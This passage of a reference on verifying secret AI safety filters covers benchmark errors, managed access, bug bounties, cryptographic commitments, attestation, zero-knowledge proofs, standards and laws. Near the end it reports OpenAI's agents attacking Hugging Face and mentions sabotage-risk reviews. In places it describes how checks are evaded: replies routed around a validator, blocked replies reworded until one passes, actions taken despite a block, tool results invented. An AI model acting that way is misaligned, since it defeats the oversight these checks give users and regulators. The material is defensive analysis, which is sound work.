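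FrontierMath's problems were written privately from scratch, but many still contained mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows that the June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

Those errors arose because research-level problems with a single correct answer are hard to write, not because the problems were secret. Tests that accept every correct program are hard to write too. But secrecy did prevent most of the mathematicians who might have noticed the errors from reading the problems. The public benchmark's faults also lasted about a year and a half after its release, even though three experts had checked every problem. The two percentages don't show which approach leads to more errors,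 because one comes from a review of only difficult problems and the other from a review of all problems.

In both cases, somebody eventually paid for a thorough review, and that probably mattered more than whether the items were public. The owner of a private benchmark has to arrange such reviews, because outsiders can't do them uninvited. It also helps to retire and publish some items every year, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in them and judge how carefully the owner writes new ones.

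OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch AI discloses this arrangement, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI's competitors don't have the same access, so readers comparing the companies' scores have to trust that OpenAI didn't use its advantage. The same doubt can arise with any privately held test. It would arise, for example, if the owner of a safety filter shared hidden test cases with only one customer.

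### Giving details only to people who need them

Sometimes the sensitive part is a finding about how a check fails. Such a secret may take years to replace, and some outsiders have a good reason to see it. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers and their partners that reported a weakness in this screening. The team published the general finding and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

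Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it, and biosecurity experts review the request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Before they receive anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

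This is better than full publication, which would have helped people who want to get past the screening, and better than complete secrecy, which would have stopped other scientists from checking the result or improving the defences. But approved applicants will still remember what they read under the agreement. If one of them leaks the material, the owner can't replace it as it could a stolen password, so the vetting has to be right the first time.

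Strict vetting can also exclude people unfairly. A researcher at a small university in a poor country may find it harder to prove who she is than someone at a famous laboratory. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) addresses a similar problem for biological AI models rather than screening data. It proposes weighing security against fair access, and setting the level of access according to the tool's risk and the type of access a person would get. It also suggests letting people use a tool through an online interface, with oversight, instead of giving them a copy.

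The owner of a safety classifier could apply the same idea to its hidden test set. An outside researcher could submit a filter and get back its error rates without seeing the test cases. The owner would have to limit the results it returns, for the reasons that Dwork and colleagues give. A few trusted auditors would still have to read the cases, or mistakes like those in FrontierMath could go unnoticed.

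### Reporting flaws and paying for them

Outsiders also find flaws without anyone's permission and must then decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, which is standard practice in software security, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the owner and publishes it later. A deadline stops the owner from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the owner 90 days to fix a flaw. If the owner fixes it in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix.

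This works well for a rule-based validator, which its owner can often correct within a day. A classifier may have no complete fix even after 90 days. The finder could then tell customers about the risk by publishing what kind of content the classifier misses and how often, but withhold the examples. If several companies use the same classifier, the finder also has to reach all of them before publishing, which is difficult when anyone can download the classifier.

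People who find flaws need some protection too. An owner who threatens to sue them will receive fewer reports, but the flaws will remain. Owners give up little by publishing a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

A bug bounty goes further and pays for reports, as Anthropic did when it paid $55,000 for attacks on the demonstration of its filters. The formula for random checks also gives a rough estimate of what a bounty can find. If each of 20 participants has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will find it. But people who have read the same papers tend to try the same attacks, so the true figure is probably lower. An owner who wants more from a bounty should recruit participants with different skills and languages, not just more participants.

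A bounty with no successful claims is only weak evidence that a filter is safe, since the prize may have been too small or the rules too narrow. Readers can judge how strong the evidence is only if the owner publishes how many people took part, how long they spent, what counted as success and which version they tested. Some bounties, such as OpenAI's 2025 bounty for the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It's reasonable to keep the methods they discover secret, but the company can publish the number of attempts and successes without helping an attacker.

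## Proving which validator ran without publishing it

A bounty tests one version of a filter, and the owner can quietly replace it afterwards. Publishing the source code wouldn't prevent this. The shop from the refund example could post one set of rules on its website and run another on its server, and a refused customer couldn't tell.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) made this point about automated decisions in general, from credit approvals to tax audits. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and a person can still wonder whether the disclosed rule decided her own case.

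They propose that owners prove a property they call procedural regularity, which means applying one fixed set of rules consistently to everyone. The rules can stay secret as long as the owner can show that:

- the same rule produced every decision;
- the owner settled and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect;
- the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision;
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random choices.

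The timing matters because an owner who writes the rule after seeing the applicants can always write it to reject a particular person. The condition on randomness matters in the article's case study, the lottery the US government uses to award some visas. If a program draws fresh random numbers on every run, an official can rerun it until a friend wins, and reading the code won't reveal this.

### Sealing the rules in advance

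The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. Suppose the shop has a rule that it wants to hide from dishonest customers: its program flags any refund above $137 for a person to check. The shop can commit to this rule as follows:

1. It puts the complete rules in a file, with the program and library versions, and picks a random 256-bit number.
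2. It computes a hash of the number followed by the file, and publishes the hash somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.
3. It writes the same hash in every log entry, next to the input, the snapshot and the verdict.
4. Months later, it gives the file and the number to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.
5. The auditor picks a random sample of log entries and replays them with the rules in the file.

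With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash, so a match shows that the shop hasn't changed the rules since it published the hash. Replaying the sample then tests whether the shop followed them.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, a former employee who remembers everything in the file except the threshold could hash 1,000 versions, one for each whole-dollar amount up to $1,000, and see which hash matches. A laptop can do this in well under a second. Rando and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts similarly, by trying likely phrases. With the random number, each of the 1,000 versions has about 10^77 possible hashes, far too many to try.

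The number also needs a fixed length. If it ended in 1 and the file began with "37", the shop could later claim that the 1 belonged to the file and that the threshold had always been 137.

How much the replay proves depends on the sample. If 1% of 10,000 verdicts broke the rules, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the shop altered only one verdict, the chance is 3%, so a customer with a complaint should be able to request a replay of her own case. The shop also has to commit to the log's contents before the auditor picks the sample, because it could otherwise rewrite them. One way is to include a hash of the previous entry in each entry and publish the latest hash every day. Changing an old entry would then change every hash after it.

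The shop can also commit to the seed for its random refund audits before the month starts, so that it can't choose a convenient one later. But because it knows the seed, it could still give a friend an order number that will escape an audit. To prevent this, the program can combine the seed with a public lottery result drawn after the orders come in.

A commitment doesn't force its owner to open it. An owner can claim to have lost the random number, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the owner and assume the worst about the missing rules. An owner could also publish commitments to several different sets of rules and open whichever looks best, so the auditor has to check that only one commitment was in force at a time.

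For a simple rule-based validator, this is probably enough proof for most people, and it requires almost no resources. But the auditor eventually sees the rules, and the customer has to wait for the audit.

### Reproducible builds and a public log

A compiler translates source code into a binary that a processor can execute, so an auditor who reads only the source hasn't seen the program that the server runs. Compiling the same code twice often gives different binaries, because the compiler may record the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes such differences, so the same source, compiler and settings always give the same binary, bit for bit.

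Anyone with the source can then compile it and compare the binary's hash with the one the owner announced. If the source is secret, an auditor can do this under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement that the program with this hash is the one they examined. The public learns the hash and the auditor's opinion, but none of the rules.

A trained classifier needs an extra step because its behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Repeating the training exactly is rarely practical, so the owner hashes the finished weights and treats them as another fixed file in the build. The build then shows which weights the program loads, but not how the owner produced them.

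The owner should also list every release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Otherwise it could show the auditor one build and give a particular customer another. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers everything. To confirm that a log of a million releases includes a build, a customer needs only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. From time to time, outsiders have to compare the top hashes they receive, in case the owner shows different logs to different people.

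This requires the owner to compile one extra time per release and to make builds repeatable, which can take considerable work for old software. People who rely on the result have to trust the compiler, since a compromised one would insert the same flaw into everyone's copy. They still can't tell whether the server is running the binary in the log.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce a signed record of what they are running. They set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When a program loads into the enclave, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that the program's owner can't use directly.

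*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let the developer of an AI agent prove that an open-source validator checked a reply. The validator and a small program around it run in the enclave, and the developer's private agent loads afterwards. For each reply, the enclave returns a signed document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's request and the reply. The user computes the measurement from the public code and the hash from the request and reply, checks that both match the document, and checks the signature against the cloud provider's public key.

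The design can also work with secret rules. The program in the enclave would be public, but it would load the rules from a private file, check the file against a published commitment, and then apply the rules. A user would learn that the committed rules gave the verdict without learning what they are.

In Jin and colleagues' tests on Amazon's cloud, running in the enclave made validators and replies 25–38% slower. Signing the document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. Because the enclave needs a lot of memory, the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. The cheaper server is one of the smallest Amazon rents, so a company that already uses large servers would see a much smaller increase. The researchers also simulated 210 attacks that changed the validator's code, the signed document or the reply, and the user's check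 caught every one.

In one of the experiment's tests, however, the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside company's servers, and the enclave held only the program that called it. Users therefore still had to trust that company to run the real Llama Guard. Removing the need for that trust would require running the classifier itself in protected hardware, which the experiment didn't measure.

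Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list it in an append-only log. A phone sends data only to a server that can attest to running software listed in that log, so users are protected without having to check anything themselves.

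Apple built this arrangement to protect privacy, but it could also prove which safety filter a server runs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that staff have no way to load additional software while a server is running, even during an outage. That requirement would matter for safety filters too, because a measurement taken when a program starts reveals little if somebody can add code later.

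Techstrong.it reports that researchers can download the binaries of each release of the system and run them on their own computers, but that Apple has released the source code of only some components. To check the rest, researchers have to work out what the binaries do without the source, which is slow.

Attestation requires trust in whoever makes the hardware and guards its signing keys. In Jin and colleagues' setup, that is Amazon, which has no obvious reason to help a small developer cheat. Attestation is less reassuring when a company attests to its own servers in its own building, because anyone who extracts a signing key can sign false documents.

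### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. Kroll and colleagues describe how a rule's owner can publish separate commitments to the rule, the input and the decision, then prove that applying the rule to the input gives the decision. The owner can also prove facts about the secret rule, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

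For a rule that compares two numbers, such a proof takes little work. A neural network performs billions of multiplications, and the proof has to cover all of them. It's feasible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. The checker can detect the error without redoing the multiplication. It picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies both sides by them. The right side gives 19 + 3 × 22 = 85 and 43 + 3 × 51 = 196. On the left, multiplying by the second matrix gives 23 and 31, and multiplying those by the first gives 85 and 193. Since 196 isn't 193, the claim is false. The check would have missed the error only if the second random number had been 0.

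Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while this check takes about 50 million. Proofs for neural networks use more elaborate versions of the idea. The person checking doesn't have the weights, so the prover must also show that the sums come from the committed weights. The prover must also mask the sums with random numbers so that they don't reveal the weights.

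These proofs need exact arithmetic, so developers first convert the model to whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for several language models and fixes how every step rounds. Even without a proof, the conversion removes the rounding differences that can flip a classifier's verdict near its threshold.

The conversion also changes the model. The whole-number version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. Two newer Qwen models scored about 1.5 percentage points lower on a multiple-choice exam after conversion. An owner who converted a safety classifier would have to measure its error rates again.

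### How long a proof takes

Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to be useful. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model of that size. Proving can be slow on ordinary processors even for small models, as *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found for the GPT-2 family.

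Solberg's system and FlashProve, both from November 2026, are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
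| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | One graphics chip | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | One graphics chip | About 110 tokens per second | Help Net Security |

Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as running the model with Solberg's system, and about 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for a filter that checked a million such requests a day would cost $64,000 a day.

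Only FlashProve suits a secret validator, because it hides the weights. Solberg's proofs don't include the masking, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, supports only models that use just part of their network for each token, and doesn't hide the model's architecture. The time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights. FlashProve is still a research prototype, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or other labs.

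A proof may also arrive too late to hold back a harmful reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve gets its speed by processing requests in batches of 24. A batch takes nearly four minutes when each request is 1,024 tokens long. A user then has to download a proof of about 19 MB and spend at least 17 seconds checking it.

Solberg notes that FlashProve by default proves only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot's long replies, but a safety classifier that answers "yes" or "no" needs only one token. The classifier's policy and the message would have to fit within the 1,024-token limit, which is often enough for a short message but not for a long conversation.

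The owner can also choose to prove only some of the verdicts. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as running the filter, proving a random 1% of verdicts increases total computation by about half. The owner must commit to all the verdicts before anyone picks the sample, or it could run the real filter only when it expected to have to prove the result.

The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a sample of the intermediate values within a single run. The owner commits to all of these values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and later reveals a few. This is thousands of times faster than a full proof, but the sample can miss a small change to the calculation, and each check reveals some of the weights.

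### What each method asks people to trust

| | Reproducible build and log | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | This source gives the binary with this hash | This program ran and returned this output | The committed model gives this verdict on this input |
| Whom or what to trust | The compiler, the person who rebuilds it, and people who watch the log | The chip maker or cloud provider, and the program's own security | The mathematical assumptions and the software that checks proofs |
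| Who must see the validator | Whoever rebuilds it | Nobody, if a public program loads committed rules | Nobody |
| Added cost | One compilation per release | 25–38% more time in Jin and colleagues' tests | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computation |

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in other people, but their software can have bugs. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and wrote a slow checker in Lean as a reference for the fast one. Help Net Security reports that the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check, as with any formal proof.

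For a secret classifier that has to answer within a second, attestation is the realistic choice today. Builds and logs complement it, because without them a signed measurement is only the hash of a program nobody has examined. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for disputed verdicts and random samples. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar order of preference. It proposes mainly recomputing samples on isolated machines, and using zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to become the better option.

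All of these methods can make an independent test more useful. If an auditor measures a classifier's error rates and records the commitment to its weights, customers who receive proofs for the same commitment know that those rates were measured on the classifier they are using.

### Wrong rules, skipped checks and ignored blocks

Proof that a validator ran does not show that it works well. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe content, and a signed document would still have confirmed that it ran on the content it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public validator and adjust the agent to get around it, so the researchers warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

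Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, goes further and argues that technical tools can't prevent discrimination on their own, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, an owner can prove that a secret rule ignores race, but the rule may still use a postcode that predicts race. Somebody has to compare the rule's results for different groups, which requires data about people in addition to the proof.

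Proofs also cover only the outputs that someone submits. An owner could send a thousand replies through the validator and a thousand around it, and the proofs for the first thousand would all be valid. The owner could also reword a blocked reply until a version passed, then show only that version's proof. Numbering the proofs would expose missing attempts, and a customer's device could reject any reply without a proof, much as Apple's phones reject servers that aren't running listed software.

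That doesn't help with outputs that never reach a customer, such as an agent's work inside the company. MIRI proposes to record these with network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines, so that inspectors can compare what the computers did with what the owner declared. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkAgent* that a dishonest provider of an agent could invent the result of a web search or other tool, as well as swap the model. A proof that the model ran correctly on an invented search result would still be valid.

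Finally, a system can proceed even after its validator returns "block". The shop could have a valid proof that its validator blocked the $95 refund and still have paid it. To prevent this, the payment service would have to require proof that the validator accepted that exact payment, and the shop's agent would need to have no other way to pay.

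## Independent verification under standards and laws

A customer who has proof that a particular validator ran still needs to know whether it works. Owners test their own validators, but they also choose what to test and what to publish, so customers have good reason to want tests by an independent verifier. Engineers know how to do most of that testing. The disputes are mainly about whether the owner has to give the verifier access, who pays, and what the verifier may publish.

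### Testing the refund validator

Suppose the shop's bank hires a verifier to examine the refund validator. She reads the written specification before any code, because people who read the code first tend to assume that it does what the shop intended. She then works out which refunds would violate each constraint. Some constraints are ambiguous. If the shop allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery", she has to ask whether day 30 counts and which time zone applies.

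She then compiles the source code, checks that the result matches the program on the server, and replays a random sample of logged decisions from their snapshots.

A replay repeats any mistake in the rules, so a colleague who hasn't seen the code writes a second validator from the specification. They then run both programs on 100,000 proposed refunds, many of them right at the limits. Every disagreement points to a bug in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the specification.

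Agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence than it seems. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on each. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if the mistakes had been independent, because some cases are hard for everyone.

The verifier also has to test her own tests by planting faults in the validator. For example, she changes the balance rule from "amount ≤ paid − refunded" to "amount < paid − refunded" and reruns her tests. This changes the result only when the refund exactly equals the balance. If she has no test case for a refund of exactly $90 on the order with $90 left, every test passes and she knows that her tests have a gap. Programmers call this mutation testing, and software can make thousands of such changes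 automatically.

Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose her colleague plants 20 faults in a larger validator, and her tests find 16 of them plus 4 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, she has found 80% of the real ones too, so there were about five in total and about one remains. Planted faults are often easier to find, so the number remaining may well be higher.

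A safety classifier needs different tests because its specification isn't exact enough for someone to write a second version that should give the same results. The verifier has to collect examples the owner hasn't seen, have at least two qualified people label each one without seeing the classifier's output, and count the classifier's errors.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the verifier shows a validator 3,000 outputs that it should block, and it blocks them all. Its failure rate isn't necessarily zero, since she may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result by setting this equal to 5%:

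$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, for cases like those she tested. If she sees some failures, the bound rises:

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
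| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

To bound false accepts, the verifier needs 3,000 outputs that the validator should block, and to bound false rejects, she needs another 3,000 that it should pass. A separate bound for Portuguese requires 3,000 outputs in Portuguese. OpenAI's 772 test images for biological risk would have given a bound of about 0.4% at best, and only if the filter should have blocked every image and did.

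The trials also have to be independent. Running a deterministic validator 3,000 times on one output counts as a single trial. If she makes 3,000 outputs by rewording 30 scenarios, and the validator tends to get all versions of a scenario right or all of them wrong, she has closer to 30 trials and a bound of 10%. If the owner fixes a fault halfway through, she has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

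The bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they search for outputs that the validator misses rather than drawing outputs at random. A verifier can report how long skilled testers searched and what they found, but can't use that to calculate a failure rate against future attackers.

### What existing standards supply

The bank may also ask why it should trust the verifier. Several international standards answer parts of that question:

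| Standard | Whom or what it covers | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validated methods, estimates of uncertainty, impartiality, confidentiality |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | Rules on how separate the inspector is from the company that makes or uses the item |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems | Competence requirements for the auditors |
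| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdown controls | Degrees of independence that depend on the danger |

A company can easily overstate what a certificate or accreditation shows. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42006 checks whether a company manages its AI systems according to ISO/IEC 42001. The resulting certificate may show that the company has a process for testing filters, but it doesn't give any filter's error rate. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is better evidence about test results, but only for the methods that the accrediting body has assessed, so a laboratory's accreditation for testing toys doesn't cover testing safety classifiers.

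IEC 61508 sets out how independent an assessor must be for each of its four safety levels. At the lowest, a person who didn't work on the system can assess it, and at the highest, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. At the levels in between, the assessor may have to come from a separate department, depending partly on how new and complex the design is. Owners of validators could follow the same pattern. A colleague from accounting could reasonably check a validator's refund rules, but an outside organisation needs to check a filter meant to stop an AI system from helping with biological weapons.

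No ISO or IEC standard yet specifies how to test an AI output validator or how many errors it may make. ISO/IEC TS 4213 partly covers safety classifiers because it describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, but it doesn't specify which harmful content to test them on, who should label that content, or what score is good enough. A laboratory could write its own method and seek accreditation for it, though customers would then have to judge whether the method was sound.

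### Slot machines as a precedent

Gambling regulators have dealt with secret code for decades. In Nevada and many other places, a manufacturer can't put a slot machine in a casino until the regulator's own laboratory, or a private one it has approved, has examined the machine. The manufacturer gives the laboratory source code that players and competitors never see. The laboratory checks the random number generator, calculates the share of stakes the machine pays back in the long run, and records a hash of the approved program. Inspectors can later compare that hash with the hash of the program in a machine on the casino floor.

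Reading the code saves a lot of testing. Suppose a simplified slot machine has three reels with ten symbols each, and pays 900 coins for three sevens on a stake of one. Anyone who reads the code can see that the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, so the machine pays back 90% of stakes on average. Because wins are rare and large, a player would need about 1.2 million spins to estimate that percentage to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

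The gambling precedent supports the idea that the public can accept a secret program if a competent outsider has read it. But gambling regulators have three advantages that AI customers lack. A casino needs their permission to operate. They can set exact requirements, such as Nevada's minimum payback of 75%, whereas no regulator has set a maximum miss rate for a safety filter. An approved machine can also run the same program for years, while an AI company may retrain a filter within weeks.

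An outsider who is shown secret code may also misuse it. Ronald Harris, an engineer who tested gambling machines for Nevada's regulator, used what he knew to rig some of them. The authorities caught him in 1995 after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. An owner who lets a verifier read a classifier's weights should therefore record who opens them, and preferably let nobody work on them alone.

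### What the law lets owners remove

AI companies don't need such a licence, but the EU and California now require the largest developers to disclose some information about their safeguards, while allowing them to withhold some details.

In the EU, makers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask a company for a detailed description of its safety mitigations, including filters on outputs. Under Measure 10.2, the company publishes a summary where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, with details removed "to not undermine the effectiveness" of the mitigations and to protect sensitive commercial information.

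The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

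| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of the company's safety framework and of its report on each model | The framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments |
| What officials get | The unredacted framework, and detailed descriptions of mitigations on request | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models |
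| Must the company explain what it removed? | Measure 10.2 doesn't require it | Yes |
| How long must it keep the full version? | At least 10 years after release, for the detailed descriptions | 5 years, for whatever it redacted |

Under the EU rule, officials can read the full description of a filter, but the public may not learn what kind of detail is missing from the summary. California's redaction clause lets the public read why a developer removed something, but doesn't require the developer to show anyone the original. A developer could claim to have removed a classifier's thresholds to protect public safety, and no official would routinely check whether the missing passage was about thresholds. A good law would require developers to explain their redactions publicly and let officials read the original text.

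SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claimed its filter for biological weapons missed 1% of dangerous answers, when its own tests showed 10%, could be violating this rule. It would not be making a false statement if it published no figure.

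These rules don't cover most of the validators in this reference. The California statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition could cover a filter for weapons information, but not a nudity filter or the shop's refund rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside audit. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and summarise the extent of outside involvement, so a developer that involved no outsiders could say so and still comply. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

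Compulsory audits require a way to decide who counts as an auditor, and two California bills address this. SB 813, as first introduced, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposes a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct.

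### Outsiders who read the unredacted version

Some companies have let outsiders check what they redact. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) saw the report with and without redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's that the redactions were reasonable.

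METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied a similar process to Claude Opus 4.6. The public version of that report left out five passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses four companies, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is short and reveals no secrets, so any verifier of a validator could include one.

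A company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of a report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, although the report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer of redactions should therefore also ask what evidence the company used but didn't publish.

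The same review shows what a reader with more access can find. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but the correspondence with METR showed that one had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the questionnaire. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

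METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. The public could have objected to the small sample, but only someone who had seen the correspondence could have known the statement was inaccurate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When METR assessed the four companies, it could use each company's most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to go further with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's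 Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. External testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which outsiders can't check if they can only send prompts to a finished product.

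On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. The company said it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

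Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's filters are strictest on this subject, and scientists complain most about false rejects there, so it's a pity that SecureBio can't publish without approval. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights after the review.

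OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

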